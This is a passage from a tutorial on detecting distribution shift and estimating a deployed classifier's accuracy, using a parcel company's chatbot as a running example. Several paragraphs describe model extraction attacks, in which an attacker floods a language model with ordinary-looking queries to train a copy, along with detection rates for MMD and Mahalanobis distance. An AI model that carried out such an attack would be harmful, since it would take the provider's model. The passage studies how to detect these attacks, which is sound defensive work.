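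Whether that is good enough depends on costs. If a wrong answer costs the company five times as much as having staff handle a message, and staff get it right, handing the message over saves money when the bot has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Handing over every flagged message would therefore save money on the complaints line, at 27%, but not with the original mix, at 11%. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more abusive messages, so the company should repeat the calculation for several thresholds.

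### When detection can't be learned

Better scores won't solve every case. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove that out-of-distribution detection is impossible to learn in some settings, and they give a condition it must meet to be learnable. They use PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, will almost certainly get close to the best possible result.

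Detection can fail when new messages have the same wording as old ones. Any score based on the text alone will be the same for a sincere "Great, thanks a lot" and a sarcastic one, however much training data there is.

There is also a problem when the messages do differ. Li and colleagues point out that the chance that a message $x$ comes from a new group depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{P(x)},$$

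where $P(x)$ is how common the message was in training and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ is how common it is among the new customers. Old chats can only provide the denominator. Suppose bluntness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for old customers and on 2 for new ones. An extremely courteous message, at −3, is so rare in the old data that a detector of rare messages would flag it. Yet it is about 3,000 times more likely under the old customers' curve than under the new customers' one.

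The theory does not rule out detectors that work in practice. Fang and Li note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practical settings, and describe when detection is learnable in some of those settings. Garov and Chaudhuri also find the earlier theory too pessimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where harder cases may need more. They show that several of the negative results become positive under this looser standard, and provide algorithms for the learnable cases.

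The parcel company therefore has no guarantee that a detector trained only on old chats will work for every kind of new customer. The company needs some messages from the customers it expects. If it has already read 300 chats from the complaints line to estimate how common abuse is, it can run the detector on those. About 90 of them should be abusive, which is enough to measure an 80% catch rate to within about 8 percentage points.

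## Detecting a change in the customers as a group

Even a perfect detector of unusual messages would miss some changes in a company's customers. If refund requests rise from 20% to 40% of the parcel company's messages, the detector won't flag them, because each one resembles thousands in the training data. To notice the change, the company has to compare whole sets of messages. A two-sample test compares a set from a reference period with one from a recent period, and calculates how often two sets from the same distribution would differ at least that much by chance.

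Comparing groups of queries works much better than scoring them one at a time for detecting model extraction, where someone sends a language model huge numbers of ordinary-looking queries and trains a copy on the answers. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found that Mahalanobis distance separated individual extraction queries from normal ones with an AUROC of only 70%, and another text detector did no better than guessing. When they compared windows of 1,500 queries with past traffic, they caught every window that contained only extraction queries.

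### A change in one proportion

The simplest test compares a single share. Suppose 2% of 10,000 reference messages were abusive, and 4% of the latest 1,000 are. With $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ for the two shares, $n$ and $m$ for the two sample sizes, and $\bar p$ for the share in both samples together, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat q - \hat p}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}}.$$

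Here $\bar p$ is 240 out of 11,000, or 2.18%, and the denominator is 0.00485. This gives a $z$ of about 4.1, above the 1.96 needed for a test at the usual 5% level. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about four times in 100,000.

This assumes that someone has counted the abusive messages correctly. If the company uses the detector from the earlier example, which catches 80% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 5% of civil ones, the share of flagged messages rises only from 6.5% to 8.0%. The false flags add noise, and $z$ falls to 1.8, which isn't significant. The company would need about 10,000 recent messages instead of 1,000 to bring $z$ back to 4.1.

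### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on one feature

A company may not know in advance which share will change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of a feature, meaning any number that the company can compute for each message, such as its length. Let $F_P(v)$ be the share of reference messages with a value of at most $v$, and $F_Q(v)$ the same share for recent messages. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

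$$D = \sup_v \left|F_P(v) - F_Q(v)\right|.$$

If the share of messages with five words or fewer is 30% in the reference set and 45% in the recent set, $D$ is at least 0.15. With 10,000 reference messages and 1,000 recent ones, a $D$ of about 0.045 is significant at the 5% level, so this change would be easy to detect.

The KS test would usually miss the rise in abuse, even though counting abusive messages directly gave a $z$ of 4.1. Moving 2% of messages from civil to abusive can't shift the curve for any feature by more than 0.02. The KS threshold is usually higher than that because it has to allow for the largest chance gap anywhere on the curve, and shares near 50% vary much more by chance than shares near 2%. A company that already knows what it is worried about should count that directly.

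Testing several features also raises the risk of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 features and an overall level of 5%, a change in any one feature counts only if it is significant at the 0.25% level.

### Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers in the messages' embeddings at once. Gretton and colleagues had proposed it as a two-sample test by 2007, and later work such as *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) relies on the account in their 2012 paper, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that is close to 1 for two similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. For reference embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and recent embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the usual estimate is

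$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

This is the average similarity within the reference set plus the average similarity within the recent set, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If those averages are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.45, the result is $0.50+0.52-0.90=0.12$. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero.

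How large the discrepancy must be to indicate a change depends on the data, and the company can use a permutation test to find out. It pools all the messages, shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of the original sizes and computes the discrepancy again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a discrepancy chance alone tends to produce. If only 10 shuffles gave a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is about 1%.

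Small groups are hard to detect this way. If a share $\rho$ of recent messages comes from a new kind of customer and the rest are unchanged, the true squared discrepancy is $\rho^2$ times what it would be if all the messages came from the new kind. It is therefore 1/400 of that value when the new customers send 5% of messages, and 1/100 when they send 10%.

### A classifier that tells old messages from new

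Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the comparison into a prediction problem.

1. Label the reference messages 0 and an equal number of recent messages 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Check whether the accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

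If the two periods have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. Its accuracy on $n_{\text{te}}$ test messages is then approximately normally distributed with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n_{\text{te}})$. For 1,000 test messages, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52.6% or more is significant at the 5% level.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, the chance that it detects a real change. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, the power is about

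$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ the significance level. For the parcel company, the best rule is to guess "new" for abusive messages and "old" for civil ones. When abuse rises from 2% to 30%, this rule is right 64% of the time, and 100 test messages give a power of 89%. When abuse rises from 2% to 4%, it is right only 51% of the time. Even 1,000 test messages then give a power of just 16%, and reaching 80% would take more than 15,000.

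The main advantage of this test is that it shows what has changed, because the company can read the messages that the classifier most confidently assigned to the recent period. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used the test to distinguish conference papers in different subject areas and succeeded every time, with between 138 and 394 test papers. However, messages to the same company from two different months will usually differ far less than papers from two research fields.

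A classifier will also use any clue that happens to separate the periods. If order numbers increase over time, it could sort the messages almost perfectly by order number, and the company would get an alarm every month even if its customers had not changed. The company should mask order numbers, dates and the names of current promotions before training.

### Which version of the data to test

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They altered the images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them, removing most of one class or applying an adversarial attack. For most alterations, they varied the strength and changed 10%, 50% or all of the images. They gave each test between 10 and 10,000 altered images and recorded how often it detected a change at the 5% level.

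The comparison mainly covered ways to reduce each image to fewer numbers before testing. One option was to use the outputs of the classifier the company already has, either all the softmax probabilities or just the predicted label. Others used principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, or an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image. The table shows the share of changes that some of the combinations detected.

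| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities, KS tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components, KS tests | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Chosen labels, chi-squared test | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier of old and new images | 21% | 51% | 67% |

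The softmax probabilities did best overall. A trained classifier filters out much of the detail that doesn't matter for its task, so its outputs compactly summarize what does. The chosen labels were much less useful, presumably because a label stays the same when its probability falls from 95% to 60%. Running a separate KS test on each number, with the Bonferroni correction, worked about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers.

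This finding is encouraging for a company whose bot is confidently wrong. In the courtesy-word example, the classifier's average confidence rose from 90% to 93% when blunt customers arrived, so monitoring average confidence would have suggested an improvement. But the share of messages the classifier labelled as complaints would have jumped from 45% to 95%, and a test on the full outputs would have detected that within a few dozen messages.

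Small changes were still hard to detect. When only 10% of the images were altered, the best method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues also found a significant difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which are supposed to be interchangeable: the sixes in one set lean slightly more to the right. This difference didn't affect the classifier, so a significant result is a reason to estimate the harm but doesn't prove there is any. The experiments covered only images, and the researchers left text and continuous monitoring to later work.

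### Tests on language model traffic

More recent studies have filled part of that gap. Liu and colleagues tested MMD on 14 pairings of normal and extraction queries, mixed in different proportions. Of the six other methods they tested, Mahalanobis distance came closest to matching MMD.

| Extraction queries in the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
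| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% extraction queries than MMD did, but it also raised more false alarms. A company that checked 1,000 normal windows would investigate 142 false alarms with Mahalanobis distance and 3 with MMD.

The MMD threshold was stricter than intended. Liu and colleagues set it so that 5% of comparisons between two sets of normal queries would exceed it, but the score for each new window is an average of 20 comparisons. Averages vary less than single comparisons, which probably explains why the false alarm rate was far below 5%. In a follow-up on five of the pairings, a slightly lower threshold raised detection at the 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, and false alarms from 0% to 1.6%.

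Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran KS tests on the scores of four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. With a sliding window of the latest 100 scores, the tests detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 prompts on average. This was fast, but the shift was far larger than a small increase in insults would be, because the reference prompts were harmless and the changed streams were mostly harmful.

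A company usually has many more old messages than new ones. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a test for samples of unequal size. The test pools the two sets and measures the share of old messages whose nearest neighbour is also old. With 10,000 old and 1,000 new messages, chance alone would give about 91%, and a clearly higher share means that the new messages differ from the old ones. In experiments on machine-written text and on false statements by language models, the test was competitive with kernel methods such as MMD. Nobody seems to have compared all these tests on real complaints, so a company would do well to mix known numbers of complaints-line chats into ordinary traffic and see which test detects the change first.

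### Many messages from the same few customers

The calculations so far treat messages as independent. But five customers sending eight abusive messages each would account for all 40 in the example, and five people are weak evidence that the customers as a group have changed.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

$$1+(b-1)r,$$

where $b$ is the number of messages per customer and $r$ is the correlation between messages from the same person. If each customer sends ten messages and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 recent messages then carry only as much information as 182 independent ones. If the reference period has the same pattern, $z$ falls from 4.1 to $4.1/\sqrt{5.5}$, or about 1.8, and the increase is no longer significant.

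*Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) measured the effect of ignoring such clusters. In simulations with no real difference, tests that ignored the clusters gave false alarms up to 14.2% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test that accounted for the clusters gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

To keep the clusters intact, the parcel company would shuffle whole customers, with all their messages, between the two periods instead of shuffling single messages. It would be easier to count customers instead of messages and test whether the share who were abusive at least once has risen. Counting only opening messages would also remove the repeats, but would miss customers who turn abusive later in a conversation.

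### Testing every day

A monitor runs repeatedly, and each run is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the company tests at the 5% level every day for 100 days, nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{100}=99.4\%.$$

It should expect about five. In practice the daily results won't be fully independent, because every test uses the same reference messages. If those messages happen to contain unusually little abuse, false alarms will come in runs.

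*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on scores that one language model gave to another's replies. The monitor repeated an ordinary $z$-test after every new score, which Li describes as standard industry practice. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. Some of its apparent successes were also luck, since the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

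If the company knows it will test for exactly 100 days, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, and test at the 0.05% level each day. That raises the threshold for $z$ from 1.96 to about 3.5, which the increase in the example would still exceed. But most monitors have no end date, so the company can't know how many tests to divide by.

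Another option is to run the monitor on many stretches of quiet past traffic and choose a threshold that it rarely crosses. Leong did this for the sliding-window KS test, and the false alarm rate on 200 new quiet streams was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier. This threshold controls false alarms only over a period as long as the streams used to set it. The risk of a false alarm keeps rising if the monitor runs for longer.

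### Test martingales and Ville's inequality

A test martingale is a running score that the company can check after every message, for as long as it likes, without increasing the risk of a false alarm beyond a fixed limit. The usual explanation is a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of $M_0=1$ and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. After each message the wealth is multiplied by a factor $E_t$:

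$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,E_t.$$

The gambler may choose each bet in the light of past messages, but the factor must average 1 if nothing has changed, which makes the game fair. Ville's inequality then limits the gambler's luck:

$$\Pr\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha=5\%$, the company raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20. To see why the limit holds, suppose that many gamblers play and each stops on reaching 20. Their average wealth can't exceed 1, because the game is fair. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those gamblers alone would push the average above 1.

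Suppose the gambler bets that abuse has risen from 2% to 4%. An abusive message multiplies the wealth by $0.04/0.02=2$, and a civil one by $0.96/0.98\approx0.9796$. If abuse is still 2%, the average factor is $0.02\times2+0.98\times0.9796\approx1$, so the bet is fair. If abuse has risen to 4%, the wealth typically grows by about 0.8% per message and reaches 20 after about 380 messages.

The bet loses money while nothing changes. After 1,000 quiet messages the wealth has typically shrunk to about 0.002, and if abuse then doubles, the gambler needs nearly 1,200 messages to get from there to 20. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this delay by adding up the evidence from every possible starting point. It raises an alarm when

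$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\frac{M_t}{M_i}\ge c.$$

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. False alarms will happen eventually, but the average wait for one is at least $c$ messages. At 1,000 messages a day, a $c$ of 20,000 means an average wait of at least 20 days.

In Li's experiments, a betting monitor raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. Page–Hinkley, a more traditional change detector, also raised few false alarms after careful tuning. But on the first dataset, it detected one subtle change in only 8% of runs, while the betting monitor detected it in 97%.

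### WATCH

The bet on abuse requires the company to know the old rate exactly. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on conformal test martingales, which use ranks instead. Each new case gets a strangeness score $v$, and its p-value is roughly the share of $n$ reference cases that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The gambler bets on the next one with the factor

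$$h(p)=1+\epsilon\,(p-0.5),\qquad \epsilon\in\{-1,0,1\}.$$

Choosing $\epsilon=-1$ is a bet that new cases will be stranger than the old ones. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

A standard martingale of this kind also raises alarms for harmless changes. WATCH tries to prevent this with two monitors. One looks only at the inputs. When it notices a change, the main monitor starts to reweight the reference cases so that they match the new mix, using importance weights estimated from the data:

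$$p = \sum_i \tilde w_i\left[\mathbf 1\{v_i>v_{\text{new}}\}+u\,\mathbf 1\{v_i=v_{\text{new}}\}\right].$$

The sum includes the new case itself, the weights $\tilde w_i$ add up to 1, and $u$ is a random number that breaks ties. If reweighting accounts for the change, the main monitor doesn't raise an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the reference for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor does, the likely cause is concept shift.

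Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular and image data. When they harmlessly changed the mix of people in a medical spending survey, the standard martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not. WATCH also did not react to mild brightness changes in photographs, but it did react to severe ones. It detected a concept shift after an average of 116 to 190 cases, depending on the dataset, while a method that tracked the model's errors directly needed 537 to 803. Under the weaker Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee, WATCH's advantage over error tracking was much smaller, and on one dataset it disappeared.

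The main monitor needs the correct answer for each case. A parcel company has correct answers only for messages that staff have checked, so it could run the input monitor on every message and the main monitor on a checked sample.

The bot's accuracy can fall without the main monitor raising an alarm. If abuse rises from 2% to 30% and the bot handles each group exactly as before, its accuracy would fall from 94.5% to 87.5%, but reweighting would explain the change completely, so nothing would trigger the main monitor. WATCH is designed for models that report a range of possible answers and can widen it when cases get harder. A bot that always acts on its best guess can't do this, so the input monitor's signal is worth investigating even when the main monitor raises no alarm.

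### Choosing the reference period

The parcel company could compare recent messages with the original training data, with last month's messages or with those from the same month last year, and each choice causes its own errors. If the training data come from June, the Christmas rush will set off an alarm every December, even though the company knows that customers are more impatient then. Messages from the previous December are a better comparison for seasonal effects, but a new bot won't have any.

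A monitor that uses last month as its reference is likely to miss slow change. Suppose abuse rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 2% to 4% over 20 weeks, and the company gets 1,000 messages a week. Comparing each week with the one before gives an expected $z$ of about 0.1 every time, so the company would probably never notice the rise. Comparing each week with a fixed reference of 10,000 messages gives an expected $z$ of about 2.1 after ten weeks and 4.1 after twenty. Real traffic does drift like this. In the WildChat messages, Seegmiller and Preum found that early prompts were more casual, while later ones tended to be longer and to contain detailed formatting instructions.

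Adding every new message to the reference causes a similar problem. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that the new kind of message enters the reference after a change and makes later ones look normal. This is worst for early changes, when the reference is still small. Liu and colleagues found that when extraction queries made up just 1% of the reference, detection of windows containing 5% extraction queries fell from 60% to 31%. When they made up 5% of the reference, MMD caught almost none of those windows and flagged 63% of the normal ones.

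A fixed reference solves this but complicates the statistics, because every new message is compared with the same old ones. Suppose the reference has only four messages. The chance that a new message is longer than all of them is one in five. If it is, the four were probably shorter than average, and the chance that the next message is also longer than all of them rises to one in three. Kuang and Xia derive the exact rule. If $N_j$ earlier messages have landed in position $j$ among $n$ reference messages, the chance that message $t$ does so is

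$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

They use this to set fair bets, so Ville's guarantee still holds. WATCH fixes its reference set once it starts reweighting, so by their argument its guarantee may not hold exactly after that.

A fixed reference also has to be large. Kuang and Xia prove that the size of the reference limits how well any test of this general kind can perform, however many new messages arrive. With 200 reference messages, for example, the margin of error on a 2% abuse rate is about two percentage points, which is as big as the increase the company wants to detect.

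The alarm threshold should also allow for seasonal and weekly variation. Random halves of the same month are more alike than two different weeks, so a threshold based on random halves will be too low. Leong found that false alarms from the KS monitor rose 5.4-fold on varied production traffic unless he recalibrated it on representative traffic. The parcel company could compare each past week with the reference and set the threshold above the usual differences.

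### Choosing the window and the features

A short window detects large changes quickly but misses small ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests on five pairings, MMD detected windows with 5% extraction queries 1.2% of the time when the window held 100 queries and 74.4% of the time when it held 1,500. A long window delays detection and dilutes brief episodes. If abuse doubles from 2% to 4% for one day, perhaps because of a failed delivery run, the 30-day average rises only to 2.07%.

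A company can use two windows to detect both sudden changes and very gradual decay, provided it corrects for the extra test. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, compares each run with baselines over two windows for this reason.

The changes the monitor can detect depend on the features. For example, if some customers start sending one-word messages and others start sending essays, messages may show no overall tendency to get longer or shorter. Kuang and Xia show that a bet on messages ranking higher or lower than before has no signal in this case, so they add a second bet on messages moving towards the extremes. Splitting the starting wealth equally between the two bets ensures that the total is always at least half of what the better bet would have earned alone.

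General measures of text can also react to changes that don't matter. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for toxicity filters that includes a test for broad changes in language, but notes that this test can't determine whether a change matters for safety. The monitor therefore also tracks four narrower quantities, including the model's uncertainty and its risk of missing toxic messages. A parcel company might similarly combine one test on embeddings with separate counts of abuse, very short messages, missing order numbers and requests for a person.

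Another weakness of features taken from the bot's own outputs is that they change when the model does. Many companies rent their model from a provider that may update it without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that monitored hundreds of commercial access points to language models and found dozens of unexplained changes. If the parcel company's bot starts labelling more messages as complaints, the customers may have changed, or the provider may have replaced the model.

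The company can tell a change in the customers from a change in the model by keeping a fixed set of old messages and running the bot on them regularly. New customers can't affect the results on old messages, so if those results shift, the model has changed. Li tested this on the grading model. With 200 fixed items, re-scoring one after every five new replies detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 items and a quarter as many checks, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

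## Estimating whether a detected change does harm

A monitor can show that the customers have changed without showing whether the bot now makes more mistakes. When abuse rose from 2% to 4% of messages, the statistical signal was clear ($z$ was about 4.1), but the parcel bot's accuracy would fall only from 94.5% to 94.0%. A new format for order numbers could set off an alarm without affecting accuracy. Small changes can also be expensive. If 1% of the company's 1,000 daily messages contain a new kind of request, and the bot wrongly pays each of those customers £50, the company loses £500 a day while accuracy falls by about one point at most.

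### Why messages alone can't reveal accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which new messages don't come with. Suppose "Great, thanks a lot" makes up 5% of messages in both May and June, and the bot always responds by closing the case, which is right only if the customer is satisfied. In May, 90% of the customers who write it are satisfied. In June the depot loses a lot of parcels, and only 30% are. If nothing else changes, correct responses to this message fall from 4.5% of all conversations to 1.5%, lowering the bot's overall accuracy by 3 percentage points. But the messages, the bot's answers and its confidence in them are the same in both months, so no calculation on that data could reveal the fall.

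*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is impossible to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new messages without an assumption about the shift, even when the whole training distribution $P(x,y)$ and the exact mix of new messages $Q(x)$ are known. The assumption must be strong enough to leave only one possibility for $Q(y \mid x)$, the right answers to the new messages.

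Different assumptions can give different answers from the same data. In the earlier example, "my parcel still isn't here" could come from a customer who wanted tracking or one who wanted a refund. Suppose every other message is clear, and the mix changes as follows.

| Message | Training, wants tracking | Training, wants refund | New customers, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My parcel still isn't here" | 8% | 4% | 15% |
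| Other tracking requests | 72% | 0% | 45% |
| Other refund requests | 0% | 16% | 40% |

The bot answers "track parcel" to the ambiguous sentence and gets everything else right, so its accuracy in training is 96%. Under covariate shift, a third of the people who write the sentence still want a refund, so the bot is wrong on 5% of new messages and its accuracy is 95%. Under label shift, refund requests have risen from 20% to 50% of all messages. They make up 10 of the 15 percentage points in the first row, so the bot is wrong on 10% of new messages and its accuracy is 90%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right in both cases. The company could tell which shift occurred by finding out what a few dozen of the customers who wrote the ambiguous sentence wanted.

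### Reweighting old results

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. If the right answer to each message hasn't changed, the company can estimate accuracy on new customers from $n$ old labelled messages:

$$\hat A_Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $w(x_i)$ is the message's importance weight. With the parcel bot's weights of 0.714 for civil messages and 15 for abusive ones, this is the calculation that gave 87.5% for the complaints line.

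The cost is precision, because a few messages now carry much of the weight. Statisticians summarise this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Among 1,000 labelled messages, about 980 are civil and 20 abusive. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/5{,}000 = 200$. The 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 200 labels from the complaints line, which would give a margin of error of 4.6 points.

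Even that is optimistic here, because the formula treats every message as equally informative, while the bot's results vary more on abusive messages, which also have large weights. The actual margin of error is about 6 points, and the company would get the same precision from about 110 labels from the complaints line.

The company also has to know the weights. If it trains a classifier on equal numbers of old and new messages, and the classifier gives a message a probability $c$ of being new, the message's weight is $c/(1-c)$. A probability of 93.8% gives a weight of 15 and 96.8% gives a weight of 30, so a classifier error of three percentage points can double a message's influence on the result.

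A more basic problem is that old abusive messages may not represent new ones. If the bot is right on only 50% of abusive messages from the complaints line, its true accuracy across all messages on that line is 81.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 87.5%.

### Estimating a change in what customers want

Under label shift, the company needs to know the new share of each kind of request, which it can't observe directly. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates these shares from a classifier's answers, using a method called black-box shift estimation.

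Suppose a classifier flags 90% of refund requests and wrongly flags 10% of other messages. When 20% of customers want refunds, it flags $0.9\times20\% + 0.1\times80\% = 26\%$ of messages. If the share of flags rises to 50%, the new share of refund requests, $q$, must satisfy $0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.5$, so

$$q = \frac{0.5-0.1}{0.9-0.1} = 50\%.$$

With more than two kinds of request, the same reasoning gives a set of equations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of labelled old messages that get answer $i$ when the correct answer is $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of new messages that get answer $i$. The importance weights for the correct answers are then

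$$w = C^{-1}\mu.$$

In the refund example, the weights are 2.5 for refund requests and 0.625 for all other messages. Applying them to the old results shows that the classifier's accuracy stays at 90% despite the large change, because it is right on 90% of both kinds of message. A classifier that was right on 70% of refund requests and 95% of other messages would also start at 90%, but its accuracy would fall to 82.5%.

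The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its error rates stay the same. They will if customers with a given request write as they did before, which Lipton and colleagues assume. They also assume that every kind of request the classifier receives in use also appeared in training, and that its answers distinguish between the kinds. If the classifier flagged 55% of refund requests and 45% of other messages, a one-point error in the flag rate would change the estimate by 10 points, compared with 1.25 points in the first example. If it flagged both at the same rate, the method would not work.

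Angry customers are likely to break the first assumption. Suppose half of new customers want refunds, but they ask so bluntly that the classifier flags only 60% of their requests. It flags 35% of all messages, so the formula gives a refund share of 31% instead of 50%. Sometimes the result is obviously wrong, as when a flag rate of 8% gives a refund share of −2.5%. In a small sample this could be chance, but in a large one it would mean that the error rates had changed.

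Epidemiologists used this arithmetic decades earlier to estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect test. The parcel company can use it to estimate what share of messages are abusive. If its detector catches 80% of abusive messages, wrongly flags 5% of civil ones and flags 27.5% of all messages, the abusive share is $(27.5-5)/(80-5) = 30\%$.

### Accuracy estimates from confidence

Other methods estimate accuracy from the bot's own confidence. The simplest uses the average, so a bot whose confidence averages 88% on new messages is estimated to be 88% accurate. The estimate is right only if the bot is calibrated on the new customers. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that uncorrected estimates of this kind tend to be too high because modern networks are overconfident.

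Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which corrects for some overconfidence. The company gives each answer a confidence score $s(x)$ and chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of held-out messages below it equals the bot's error rate on those messages. The estimated error on $m$ new messages is the share below the same threshold:

$$\widehat{\text{error}}_Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[s(x_j)<t].$$

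The parcel bot is wrong on 5.5% of held-out messages, so the company sets the threshold just above the lowest 5.5% of their confidence scores. If 12.5% of messages from the complaints line fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 87.5%. Confidence scores that are inflated equally for everyone don't affect the estimate, because it depends only on which scores fall below the threshold. On a range of image and language datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

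The method assumes that the old threshold suits the new customers, and a shortcut can make that assumption badly wrong. In the courtesy-word example, the classifier was least confident about messages with a courtesy word but no "where". These made up 24% of the old customers' messages. The threshold would fall among them, because it is set so that 10% of all their messages fall below it, matching the classifier's 10% error rate. Blunt customers rarely send such messages, so only about 1% of theirs would fall below the threshold. The estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to 99%, while the true accuracy fell to 50%.

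Li and colleagues report that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and that correcting all classes by the same amount can make the differences between them worse. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and cut estimation error by 43% on real-world image classification tasks. For a service bot, the classes would be intents such as "refund". Correcting by intent would not fix a problem specific to abusive customers if they make the same requests as everyone else.

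### Tests on language models

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) is the most direct recent test of these estimates on language models. It used nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of mathematics and science questions. It tried average thresholded confidence with 17 scores, all computed from token probabilities. For each score, it set thresholds on one to four of the question sets and estimated accuracy on the others. The best score was the highest entropy at any point in the answer, with a median error of 8 percentage points. The worst score had a median error of 20 points.

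An error of 8 points is larger than the 7-point fall the parcel company would want to notice. But two groups of parcel customers probably differ less than two sets of exam questions, so the estimates might be better for parcel customers.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained their own estimator on several scores. Its accuracy depended mainly on which questions it learned from. With one set of training questions, the median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, and with four sets it was 6 to 16 points. Training sets on which the models were right about 40% to 65% of the time worked best, presumably because they contained plenty of both successes and failures. A company whose labelled messages are 94.5% successes has few failures for an estimator to learn from, and would do well to add conversations that its bot got wrong.

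A second experiment tested whether the method could predict the average score that GPT-5.4-Mini gave the models' replies in each of 11 categories of real user prompts, such as creative writing. The predictions followed the scores closely for four of the nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations were not clearly different from zero. Some of these five had done well on the exam questions, so a company would have to test the method on its own model and conversations.

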